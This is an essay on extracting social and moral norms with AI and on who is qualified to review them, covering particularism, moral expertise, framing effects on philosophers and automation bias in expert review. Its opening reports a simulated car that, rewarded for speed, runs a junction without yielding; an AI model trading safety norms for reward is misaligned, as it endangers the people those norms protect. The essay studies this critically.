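A program that doesn't distinguish mandatory norms from optional ones can be dangerous. In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) trained a program to drive a simulated car across a busy junction and rewarded it for going fast. They wrote the mandatory norms by hand, setting a speed limit of 50 km/h and the right-of-way rules. Another model learned the optional norms, about how drivers normally speed up and slow down, from simulated human drivers. These drivers stopped for crossing traffic but sometimes broke the speed limit.

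With only the learned norms, the car accelerated much as the drivers did and copied their speeding. It then crossed the junction without stopping for traffic that had priority. The drivers in its data had stopped, so a lack of examples doesn't fully explain the failure. Varys and colleagues explain that the program treated all norms as equally important, so it would break a safety norm whenever the reward for speed was high enough.

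With only the handwritten norms, the car drove legally but aggressively and finished in about 150 time steps, compared with 217 to 225 for the drivers. Varys and colleagues therefore combined the two sets. If the car chooses a forbidden speed, the system substitutes the closest permitted one. If it departs from the learned norms, it loses "reputation", which reduces its rewards until it has behaved well for a while. In the version that worked best, reputation took 45 steps to recover fully, and the car finished in about 225 steps. A statistical test could not distinguish its driving from that of the simulated humans.

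The researchers had set up the junction so that the car with only learned norms could drive dangerously, with no safety rules and crash detection switched off. They could have given it a much larger penalty for failing to stop, but then they themselves would have decided that stopping was mandatory, as they did when they wrote the rules by hand.

Richer data might help a program infer how much force a norm has, since people complain about a jerky start but may call the police about a driver who ignores a red light. But the severity of a punishment is only evidence of what a group cares about. Some families punish a daughter's choice of husband more harshly than a son's violence. A program that inferred force from punishment would correctly identify those families' priorities but would be wrong about morality.

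A rule that always takes priority causes problems too. A driver may need to break a traffic rule to let an ambulance through, so the mandatory norms also need exceptions, and somebody has to decide which ones.

### Do we need a ranking at all?

Moral particularists would expect this patching never to end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the view to the observation that exceptions to principles are common, and that exceptions to those exceptions are not unusual. Perhaps the daughter may lie to spare her father pointless grief, but not if he needs the truth to decide something about his house, unless he is too confused that day to decide. Particularists think she should attend to the details of her situation, and that no ranking of honesty and kindness could replace doing so.

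The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) sets out the main argument for particularism, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has done most to develop. It starts from holism, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If a remark would be funny, that is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. If a statement would deceive someone, that is a reason not to make it in court, but not in a game where deception is part of the fun. If holism is true, honesty has no fixed weight, and any list that assigned it one would sometimes be wrong.

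W.D. Ross held a more moderate view. He thought that certain duties, such as gratitude, always count for something, but that no principle without exceptions settles what a person should do overall. Few philosophers would deny that Ross had an ethical theory, so an ethical system can do without a fixed ranking of duties. It still needs some way to settle conflicts between them, though good judgment might be enough.

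Defenders of principles reply that holism is compatible with principles, because the exceptions may follow a pattern that we can write down. Richard Holton suggests reading "lying is wrong" as "if an action is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in this case. Selim Berker argues that if no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it is unclear what it means to say that a reason "counts in favour" of an action. His objection would also apply to the lists in *Value Kaleidoscope* if nobody supplied a formula or some other way of combining the values. A reader would then learn very little from the label "supports" about what to do.

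Even if particularism is right, a list of norms is not enough. The particularist David McNaughton called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". Particularists rely instead on a person who has learned, through experience and upbringing, to notice what matters in a situation, and a list does not supply such a person.

We would need evidence that a language model responds to the morally important details before its case-by-case verdicts could stand in for a wise person's. Particularists and their opponents generally accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so a judge who gives different verdicts on the same case must be wrong at least once, unless the options are equally good. The annotator models in Clifford and colleagues' tests changed about a fifth of their votes when they repeated a task, although those votes were about what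 a single principle favoured, not overall moral verdicts. People are inconsistent too, and newer models may be steadier, but we would still need evidence that they respond to the right details.

People do use an unranked list of principles in medicine. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four: respect patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. Beauchamp argues that each creates a firm obligation, which a person may set aside only when another overrides it, and that deciding when this happens inevitably takes judgment.

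The approach partly resembles extraction, since Annoni (2026) describes it as abstracting principles from existing clinical guidelines. Its best-known critics include Bernard Gert, whose ten principles Delphi Hybrid borrowed. They object that it lacks a theoretical foundation, and Annoni agrees that this is a limitation. In a hospital, however, the people who apply the principles can explain their decisions and change them. If an ethics committee advised the daughter to tell her father that he was staying just one more night, she could ask why his calm should come before honesty. She could also tell them that he has started writing her answers down, and they could change their advice.

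## Who is qualified to judge an extracted norm?

The ethics committee that advises the daughter might include a geriatrician, a lawyer, a philosopher and a woman who has moved her own mother into a home. Each knows different things that the daughter doesn't. Fung and colleagues call NormSage a tool for domain experts, but that description doesn't specify what the experts should be expert in.

Suppose a program has written the norm "In India, daughters and daughters-in-law look after ageing parents." The father's care home is deciding whether to give this norm to the software that contacts residents' families, so that it rings a woman first. The manager could put five questions to reviewers. (The answers here are invented.)

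| Question | Who is best placed to answer | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do people in India hold this norm? | Members of the culture and social scientists | Most do, though fewer in the cities |
| Is the wording fair? | The same people, especially the women it describes | No. People expect women to do this, but many women don't |
| Is it lawful to act on it? | A lawyer, or a clinician where professional standards apply | Ringing only women may count as sex discrimination |
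| Is it right? | An ethicist, if anyone | It burdens women for no good reason |
| Should this home adopt it? | Residents, relatives and staff, or people who speak for them | Ring whichever relative the family has named |

A norm can be widely held and also a stereotype. Suppose a good survey finds that 80% of Indian adults think daughters should care for their parents. The norm is then a fair summary of opinion, if it is reworded to describe what most Indian adults think. It is also a stereotype, because people apply it to Indian women they know nothing else about. A nurse who has read it might ring a patient's daughter three times at work before trying the son, who lives nearby. The survey can't show whether this daughter accepts the norm, let alone whether the son should be expected to do less.

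Someone who can answer one of the five questions may not be able to answer another. An aunt who has lived under the norm for sixty years knows when relatives excuse a woman from it, and what they say about her if she simply refuses. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by taking part and can't fully put into words. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) makes such knowledge central to its account of expertise. But the aunt may be wrong about how many people agree with her, as the landlords were about unmarried couples. A sociologist can correct her estimate, but can't settle whether daughters ought to do this work. A lawyer may find that the home can legally ring women first, but that doesn't show that doing so is fair. The geriatrician may know that the father settles when he hears his daughter's voice, which is a reason to ring her, but a medical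 degree doesn't help to weigh that reason against her job.

### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Few people doubt that there are experts on Indian families or Indian law. Whether there are experts on right and wrong is more disputed, and in the mid-twentieth century leading philosophers denied that they were such experts. A.J. Ayer thought that moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false. He called it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as the champion of virtue. C.D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks.

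The philosopher Peter Singer (1972) disagreed in *Moral Experts*, arguing that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who lacks these advantages. If a wealthy man overpays you, you may have to choose between honesty, which means telling him, and charity, which means giving the money to famine relief. Wanting to do the right thing doesn't settle the choice. You have to gather facts, decide which are relevant, combine them with your moral views and watch for bias. When you decide whether to eat meat, for example, the relevant facts include how much animals can suffer and how farmers rear and slaughter them, and your enjoyment of meat is likely to bias you.

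That seems right, but philosophers aren't the only people who can have good information and time to think. A nurse on a dementia ward knows more about elderly patients than most ethicists do, and a manager can give anybody an afternoon to think. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) denies that time is a mark of expertise, since an expert chess player reads a position faster than a novice. So the case for ethicists depends mostly on their training.

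It is hard to tell whether the training works, because nobody can check the results independently. A chess player who misjudges a position tends to lose the game. An ethicist who wrongly approves the norm about daughters may never find out. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, point out that, on established accounts of expertise, people are unlikely to reach a high standard without accurate feedback. Agreement among experts can partly make up for this in science, where we take it as a sign that they are converging on the truth. But moral philosophers often disagree, as Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022) note in *Atomist or Holist?*

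In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had 586 members of the public compare answers to twelve everyday dilemmas. The raters rated moral philosophers' answers no higher than ordinary people's on any of five measures, such as picking out the morally important facts. Perhaps philosophers have no advantage with everyday problems, or perhaps they have one that the raters couldn't recognise. (The same doubt applies to the ratings that put GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's.) The researchers had also picked each group's best answer to each dilemma, which could hide a difference between typical answers.

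Philosophers themselves are more confident. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that, in a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers have a stake in the answer, and those surveyed disagreed about what the expertise consists of.

Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers are well placed for a more modest role, that of the weak moral expert. A weak expert knows the moral positions philosophers take seriously and can reliably work out what follows from each. A strong expert would know which position is correct and draw the right conclusions from it, but even if a group of strong experts existed, we would have no reliable way to identify it.

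Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, describes much of his own work in similar terms. Most of us think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive pair of shoes. Yet we don't condemn people who fail to spend a similar amount to save a child in a poor country. Singer wants us to change the second judgment, but he accepts that someone could avoid his conclusion by giving up the first instead.

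An ethicist could do the same for the care home by asking why it ignores sex when hiring nurses but not when phoning relatives. The manager may have a reason, such as residents asking for their daughters, or may drop the norm. Either way, the ethicist has helped without claiming to know the moral truth.

### Taking an ethicist's word for it

Suppose the ethicist goes further and marks the norm "unfair". The manager would normally take an accountant's word about tax, but *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) reviews several reasons to hesitate before taking an ethicist's word about fairness. There may be no moral knowledge, or people may be unable to pass it on by telling others. Relying on others may also damage one's character, or get in the way of moral understanding, which involves grasping why something is right or wrong. A manager who knows only that the ethicist rejected the norm can't explain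 the decision to an indignant brother, and he won't know what to do with the next norm on the list, that the eldest son decides on his parents' treatment.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath has pointed out that this reluctance is puzzling if moral questions have objective answers, because people happily defer to experts on other factual questions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the explanation that deferring to an epistemic peer, someone about as well placed to judge as you are, looks suspicious on any subject. This fits moral questions because, without an independent check, it is hard to regard anyone as more than a peer on them.

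But the same reasoning should make the manager less sure of himself. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) attributes to McGrath the view that I can't regard my own moral judgment as more credible than other people's, so I should worry when many of them disagree with me. Sherman disputes this, but if the manager dismisses the ethicist because nobody is an expert, he can't treat his own opinion as settled.

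Moral understanding may be better than trust, but *Testimony and Moral Understanding (2013)* argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being worse than ignoring it. If the software goes live tomorrow and the manager can't see what is wrong with the norm, he would do better to heed a reliable warning. But he has little way of knowing whether the warning is reliable.

The ethicist can make trust less necessary by giving reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* holds that testimony can pass on understanding when it is cooperative, rather than one person simply deferring to another. If a reviewer writes "unfair, because it gives a duty to women that their brothers could share", the manager can test that reason on the norm about eldest sons.

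The reasons may also have to come from someone other than the ethicist. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills's account for neglecting first-hand experience. A woman who gave up her job to nurse a parent may understand what is wrong with the norm better than a philosopher who has only read about such cases. If so, she is a good source on whether the norm is right, as well as whether people hold it.

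### How steady philosophers' judgments are

Nobody can test whether an ethicist's verdicts are true, but researchers can test whether irrelevant things change them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, did this with pairs of moral dilemmas, including the two trolley cases. They varied which case people read first and had them rate each action from extremely good to extremely bad. The order shouldn't affect whether diverting the trolley is as bad as pushing a man off the bridge. Yet it affected philosophers about as much as anyone else, as Schwitzgebel's *Instability of Philosophers' Judgments* (2011) reports:

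| | Rated both actions the same, switch case first | Rated both actions the same, bridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who read the bridge case first tended to condemn the push, then judged the switch more harshly to match. People who read the switch case first were less likely to adjust their judgment of the push to match their judgment of the switch.

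The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the bridge case first. When the order of another pair of dilemmas favored the same response as the order of the first pair, the figures were 70% and 28%. He suspects that part of philosophical skill is finding principles to justify judgments already made for other reasons.

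In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 philosophers and 921 academics from other fields. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley actions the same when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

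Wording made an even larger difference. Participants chose between saving some of the people in a disaster for certain and gambling on saving all or none. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options gave the number who would be saved. The other academics shifted slightly less, from 83% to 43%.

However, the effect on the doctrine of double effect disappeared, with philosophers endorsing it about equally often in either order (59% and 62%). The choice of cases did shift their views on another principle, about harming people face to face, so the evidence that philosophers pick principles to suit their judgments is mixed. There is much stronger evidence that order and wording affect their judgments of cases.

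Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that famous cases make a poor test. Philosophers have taught the trolley problem for years, so we would expect them to repeat their settled answers whatever order the cases came in. Any who didn't may have been reporting passing reactions instead of the considered judgments on which they would build a theory. Rini also calculates from the first study that order changed only 42% of philosophers' answers about the doctrine, the difference between 70% and 28%. But that is a minimum, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The second study also weakens the point about settled answers, since philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by order.

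Kauppinen offers a different defence in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* He thinks philosophers exercise their expertise when they compare a case with related ones in the light of a theory, and then revise their verdicts in response to criticism. An online questionnaire removes most of this. The defence is plausible for moral philosophy, but it lends little support to an ethicist reviewing a spreadsheet of two hundred extracted norms alone, because that task looks much more like the questionnaire than a seminar.

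Ethicists may still have a small advantage. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on ethicists and laypeople. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, while ethicists showed no significant effect. But Horvath and Wiegmann concede that the result for this case would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Across all five cases, framing affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

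None of these experiments used extracted norms, so the effects on a real review could be smaller or larger. Still, the experiments suggest that an ethicist's judgment of a norm might depend on whether they have just rejected a cruel one or approved a kind one.

### Who gets to decide

Even an ethicist whose judgments were perfectly steady might have no right to decide. A surgeon may know better than a patient which operation would help, but still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, the democratic objection to expert rule holds that experts may explain what a group's norm implies or what effects it would have, but the people who have to live under it should decide whether to adopt it. Mintz-Woo credits the political philosopher Thomas Christiano with a similar division of labour, in which the public chooses society's aims and experts advise on how to achieve them.

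The objection is stronger in ethics than in engineering, where people who lose an argument about whether a bridge will stand can see the calculations tested. If ethicists had the last word on the norm about daughters, their moral views would count for more than other people's, and those who disagreed might have no good reason to accept this. The philosopher David Archard, whom Mintz-Woo also cites, adds that moral philosophy draws heavily on common-sense morality. Philosophers therefore can't easily claim access to moral judgments that the public couldn't reach.

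The objection applies to only some of the questions a reviewer might answer. For example, a vote by the care home's families can't settle whether most Indians hold a norm or what the law currently requires.

Winning a vote doesn't make a norm fair either. If most of the home's families are happy for the staff to ring daughters first, they can outvote the few daughters who will lose their jobs over it. This is a good reason to limit what majorities may do, but a weaker reason to hand the decision to experts, who often share the majority's prejudices. American psychiatrists, for example, officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

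The home could instead rule out certain norms in advance, such as any that assign duties by sex, and let anyone burdened by a norm challenge it. Somebody would still have to interpret the rule. In a state, judges often do this. They are experts of a sort, but they usually have to publish their reasons, and legislators can change most of the laws they apply. A company's ethics reviewer may face no such constraints. It seems reasonable to let an ethicist delay a norm until the home has answered an objection, but not impose a norm.

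Choosing who speaks for the people affected is also difficult. A relatives' association run by sons may not represent daughters. The father also has a stake in who rings and visits him. Because he has dementia, he may need a representative whose interests differ from his children's.

### Recording disagreement without an answer key

Reviewers will disagree, and no answer key exists to show who is right. Some researchers use an expert's opinion as the key. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, collected 196 dilemmas, mostly from research and engineering, each with an expert opinion. They scored language models on a sample of these by how closely the models' answers resembled the expert's in wording and meaning. Because this measures resemblance to one expert, a second expert who reached a different conclusion for good reasons could also get a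 low score.

Kilov and colleagues had no answer key, so they reported how often raters agreed. On average, 73% of the raters who compared a given pair of answers preferred the same one. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because with only eight or nine raters per comparison, raters choosing at random would produce an average majority of about 64%. A record of disagreement should therefore give the number of reviewers as well as the percentage.

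It should also show who disagreed, and about what. Suppose ten reviewers consider whether the care home should adopt the norm about daughters. Six say yes, and the four who object are the only women in the group with ageing parents. Reporting only "60% approve" would hide that. The four may also have different reasons. One might think the survey is out of date, another might have read "ring a woman first" as "ring only women", and the other two might think brothers have the same duty as sisters. A new survey could answer the first objection and clearer wording the second, but the other two women disagree with the majority about what is fair.

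The home could show the reviewers the same norms a month later in a different order to see which verdicts stay the same. If the two women still object, the home should record their objection beside the majority's view, with the reasons for both. The manager then has to choose, and should sign the decision himself instead of writing that the experts approved it.

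## What do expert reviewers do, and how well does review work?

The care home's reviewers could spend an afternoon on one norm, but NormSage produced about 20,500. Fung and colleagues want experts to help with these, and describe the program as a "human-AI collaboration tool that domain experts interface with", which should make moderation easier. But they don't specify what the experts would do, how many would read each norm, or what would happen if they disagreed. The quality ratings they report came from crowd workers, ten for each example, who had passed a qualification test and were native speakers of the conversation's language.

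Experts could do at least five things with such a list. One of NormSage's norms is that it is polite to put up cheerfully with an unwelcome situation. The program derived it from the comedy *Fresh off the Boat*, in which a boy wants to go back to Washington and his mother tells him they have to make the best of their new home.

An expert who filters the list removes entries that are false, repetitive or not norms. This norm would probably survive, but the collection also includes the claim that a light lunch is common in American culture, which only describes a habit. An expert who corrects an entry rewords it to match what people think. The mother seems to want patience from her son more than politeness, so "polite" may be the wrong word. An expert can also add context, such as noting that the norm applies to moving house but not to bullying at work. Sometimes an expert may have to settle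 a conflict, for example with a norm that people should speak up when someone mistreats them. An expert may also approve a norm for a particular use. This one might be fine in a study of television families but dangerous in a chatbot for a domestic violence helpline.

Reviewers can improve a catalogue's description of norms by filtering, correcting and adding context. But settling a conflict or approving a norm for use commits somebody to a view about what to do, and even the person who knows most about Taiwanese-American families may have no special claim to decide that.

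The best direct evidence is about how reviewers correct a model's drafts. Trained annotators in the *VideoNorms* study changed much of what the model had written. For reviewers' other tasks, most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

### Ethicists who judge cases

In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), an ethicist first judges particular cases, and the program then looks for a principle that explains those judgments.

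One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. For each case, the ethicist scores both options on the duties involved, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative for violating it, and chooses the better option. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving the driver in control scores −1 and +1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the program subtracts the other option's scores from its scores and gets +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

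| Case | Ethicist's verdict | Difference on staying in lane | Difference on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave the driver in control | 0 | +2 |
| The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | +2 | −2 |

The program then looks for thresholds that the better option always passes and the worse option never does. From these two cases, it infers that an option is better if either of these holds:

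- it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane
- it scores no more than 1 point lower on staying in lane, and no more than 1 point lower on autonomy

Roughly, the car may overrule the driver to stay in its lane, but should otherwise not interfere. Further cases, such as a driver speeding to a hospital, lead to more clauses about collisions, speed limits and harm to people.

The program also reports a contradiction when the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. The ethicist must then change a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or score them more finely. This is better than asking which norm ranks higher, because it makes the ethicist look for the reason behind the difference.

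Anderson and Anderson tested a program's principles for four areas, including search and rescue and reminding patients to take medication, by asking five ethicists 28 questions. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and on each question a majority agreed with it. However, 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or about 85%.

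Anderson and Anderson expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. It probably would, but rewording could also steer the ethicists towards the features the program already counts. They also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. In their test, the ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment.

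*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program that advises only on treatment decisions. The team based it on three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, leaving out justice because countries and philosophers disagree too much about how to distribute care. Users enter 20 facts about a case, such as how likely a treatment is to prolong the patient's life and whether the patient is competent to decide. The program returns a number from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

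Medical ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and how to connect them. The program then learned how much weight to give each connection from 69 cases, most of them from textbooks. Where a textbook gave no answer, the ethicists specified what a hospital ethics committee would most likely decide. METHAD's output matched the textbooks' or ethicists' answers in 92% of the cases it had learned from and 75% of new cases. Among the new cases, agreement was 92% when patients refused treatment, 60% when the question was whether to provide futile treatment, and 27% for mental health, though there were only three mental health cases.

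During development, the team noticed that METHAD's score was 0.3 to 0.6 too high when a competent adult refused a highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood transfusions. This was a serious error because it favoured treating people against their will. Many of the training cases paired a large benefit and few side effects with treatment, and METHAD had not learned that a patient's choice can outweigh both. The team reduced the error by adding versions of cases in which the patient's choice was decisive.

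Review worked here because the reviewers recognised the error, could work out its cause, and had the power to change the program. But the error was unusually easy to recognise, because most medical ethicists agree that competent adults may refuse treatment even if they will die without it. If METHAD had given too much weight to a relative's wishes in a case where ethicists disagree, the team might not have seen an error.

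### Experts who check rules

Reviewers can also work directly on written rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) studies how experts settle conflicts between social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules for robots. One rule might require a care robot to call emergency support within two minutes if the user falls, while another forbids the call if the emergency seems minor. Existing software can detect such a conflict, but reports it as a string of events and clock ticks that few lawyers or ethicists can read. The new tool uses a language model to explain the conflict in plain English and suggest two repairs.

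Researchers planted errors in two sets of four rules, one for a care robot and the other for a drone that monitors forests. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes per task to repair the rules. With the tool, both groups repaired everything, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. By hand, both had done half of the work when time ran out.

The tool probably helps, but the experiment had only two groups. Both used the tool for their first task and worked by hand on their second, so tiredness may explain some of the difference, although practice should have made the second task easier. More importantly, the experiment counted a repair as successful if the rules no longer conflicted. The tool can suggest deleting a rule, which can remove a conflict, so a repair could count as successful even if it left a robot that never calls for help after a fall.

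Noticing that a rule has the wrong meaning requires a different kind of check. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG? (2026)*, reviewers could compare each rule with an official text. The researchers had a version of ChatGPT turn Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data, into if-then rules. Legal experts reviewed the rules, and specialists in PROLEG, a programming language for legal reasoning, reviewed the code.

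The lawyers found that some of the model's rules changed the meaning of the law. Article 6 permits processing that is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", but the model limited these to interests essential for life or physical integrity. The lawyers objected that private property can also be a vital interest. In another rule, the model dropped the words "inter alia", meaning "among other things". If a company demands consent to processing that its service doesn't need, the regulation treats this as one factor in judging whether the consent was free, but under the model's rule such consent is never free. The model also invented a condition about an "EU legal mandate" and left out two relevant articles, on automated decisions and on transferring data abroad.

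An expert's correction can itself be disputed. The regulation's preamble describes a vital interest as one essential for someone's life, so another lawyer might defend the model's narrower wording. The study also catalogues errors without counting them, so it shows what kinds of mistake lawyers can catch, but not how many they miss.

Extracted norms can go wrong in similar ways. "Hosts usually offer again" can lose its "usually" and become a rule, and a custom for dinner guests can become a custom for all visitors. But Indian hospitality has no official text that reviewers can check a norm against. They have to compare it with their own experience, and a reviewer in Delhi may remember something different from a reviewer in Chennai.

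### Two experts, two lists

In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) had experts review machine-written rules about engineering. The aim was to find good settings for software and similar systems while testing only 24 of the possible combinations. For each task, a language model proposed up to ten rules, and an expert marked each as valid, invalid, in need of change or uncertain. The expert then answered short follow-up questions by email, such as why a setting the rules favoured had done badly.

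Two experts independently reviewed the same draft rules about a simulated software project. One rule was that more changes to the project's requirements would raise costs and leave teams idle for longer. The first expert accepted it. The second replied that it depended on the change, since small ones might be easy to adopt, and had a condition added. The first expert ended up with six rules and the second with eight, but both sets led to the same median result, 0.1239 on a measure where 0 is ideal, compared with 0.1648 when the model had no reviewed rules.

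Different ethical reviewers would probably also turn the same draft into different lists. The engineering experts disagreed about which rules needed conditions and which were too uncertain to keep, even though their question was technical and fairly narrow. A company that asks one ethicist to correct its norms should therefore not present the result as what ethicists in general think.

The equal results are much less likely to carry over to lists of norms. Srinivasan and Menzies could measure success with a single score combining the project's costs, idle time and other objectives, but no comparable score exists for norms. If a care home rang daughters first under one list and whichever relative the family had named under another, the lists would suit different people, who would disagree about which result was better.

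Even in engineering, the rules may explain only part of the success. They helped to choose four early settings. A search algorithm then chose 16 more and could make up for differences between the experts. A simple search method that used neither an expert nor a language model ranked in the top group on seven of eight tasks, as often as the expert-reviewed method, although its median results were usually somewhat worse.

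### How review goes wrong

The nine experts in that study accepted 47 of the 61 machine-written claims without changes. They changed eight, rejected one and were unsure about five. We can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether the drafts were good or the experts were too easily satisfied.

People who see a plausible answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tests the effect of showing crowd workers a language model's suggestions for subjective labelling tasks. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but the workers adopted enough of them to change the distribution of labels. Models also scored better against those labels. Similarly, if reviewers edit a program's draft norms and the edited list becomes the answer key, the program could look more accurate than it would against norms people wrote independently.

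Expertise gives only partial protection against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists could at least check each suggestion against an X-ray, whereas someone reviewing the guest norm may have only the sentence stating it, a few lines of film dialogue and a memory that the sentence has just influenced.

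The number of norms makes careful checking harder still. At two minutes each, NormSage's collection would take

20,500 × 2 = 41,000 minutes, or about 683 hours.

That is 17 weeks of full-time work for one reviewer. If three people read every norm, as in *VideoNorms*, the total is 2,050 hours, or about a year of full-time work, while NormSage can produce more norms in 8.6 seconds per dialogue. Two minutes is roughly the most that crowd workers took to compare and rate norms, and it leaves no time to call a colleague in Delhi. Srinivasan and Menzies mention that in the 1980s, engineers who built programs from experts' knowledge expected only five to ten rules per expert per day. Writing a rule takes longer than reviewing one, but at ten a day, an expert would need about eight years to get through the collection.

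A reviewer who read all 20,500 could still fail to notice that a norm is missing. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that, in a simulated flight task, people with an automated monitor missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without a monitor did. A list can have the same effect. After reading twenty accurate norms about offering food in India, a reviewer may not notice that none of them covers a guest who is fasting. The lawyers could find the missing articles because the regulation has a fixed number of them, but reviewers have no complete list of a culture's norms to check against.

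The form that reviewers or users fill in can also have omissions. Meier and colleagues warn that if METHAD's form had no question about whether a treatment would reduce a patient's quality of life, METHAD would learn to recommend treatment whenever the patient consented and would live long enough as a result. It would then sometimes recommend treatment that led to a year of excruciating pain, even if every number on the screen were correct.

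Finally, an organisation can make reviewers responsible for results they have no power to change. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look legitimate while vendors and agencies escape blame. A company could likewise advertise its catalogue of norms as "expert-reviewed" when the expert had two minutes for each norm and no say over the release. If a norm then did harm, the company could blame the expert who approved it.

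Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review and approve its case. This standard is demanding for a list of table manners, but it seems reasonable for norms that affect who gets a job or a benefit.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system's output. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

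The requirement about authority addresses part of Green's complaint. The requirement about awareness probably addresses less of it, since people who know about a bias often still have it. The law also does not cover a catalogue of norms as such. Software that used extracted norms to rank job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but software that decides which relative to call probably would not. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

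### What might make review better

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to ask reviewers for their judgment before showing them the machine's. A reviewer in Delhi could answer the question "What should a host do when a guest declines food?" before reading the guest norm. If she writes "offer once more, but not to someone who is fasting", she has supplied an exception missing from the program's version. If several reviewers describe a custom that isn't on the list, they have found an omission.

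*SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts rules from companies' guidelines. A language model scored each of 3,896 extracted rules on qualities such as clarity and completeness. The program automatically approved the rules with high scores and sent the other 28.6% to people. To check the program, experts labelled 300 rules without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it 93% of the time.

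But blind judgment is slow, as *VideoNorms* found when it had annotators write norms from scratch, so it is more realistic for a sample than for a whole collection.

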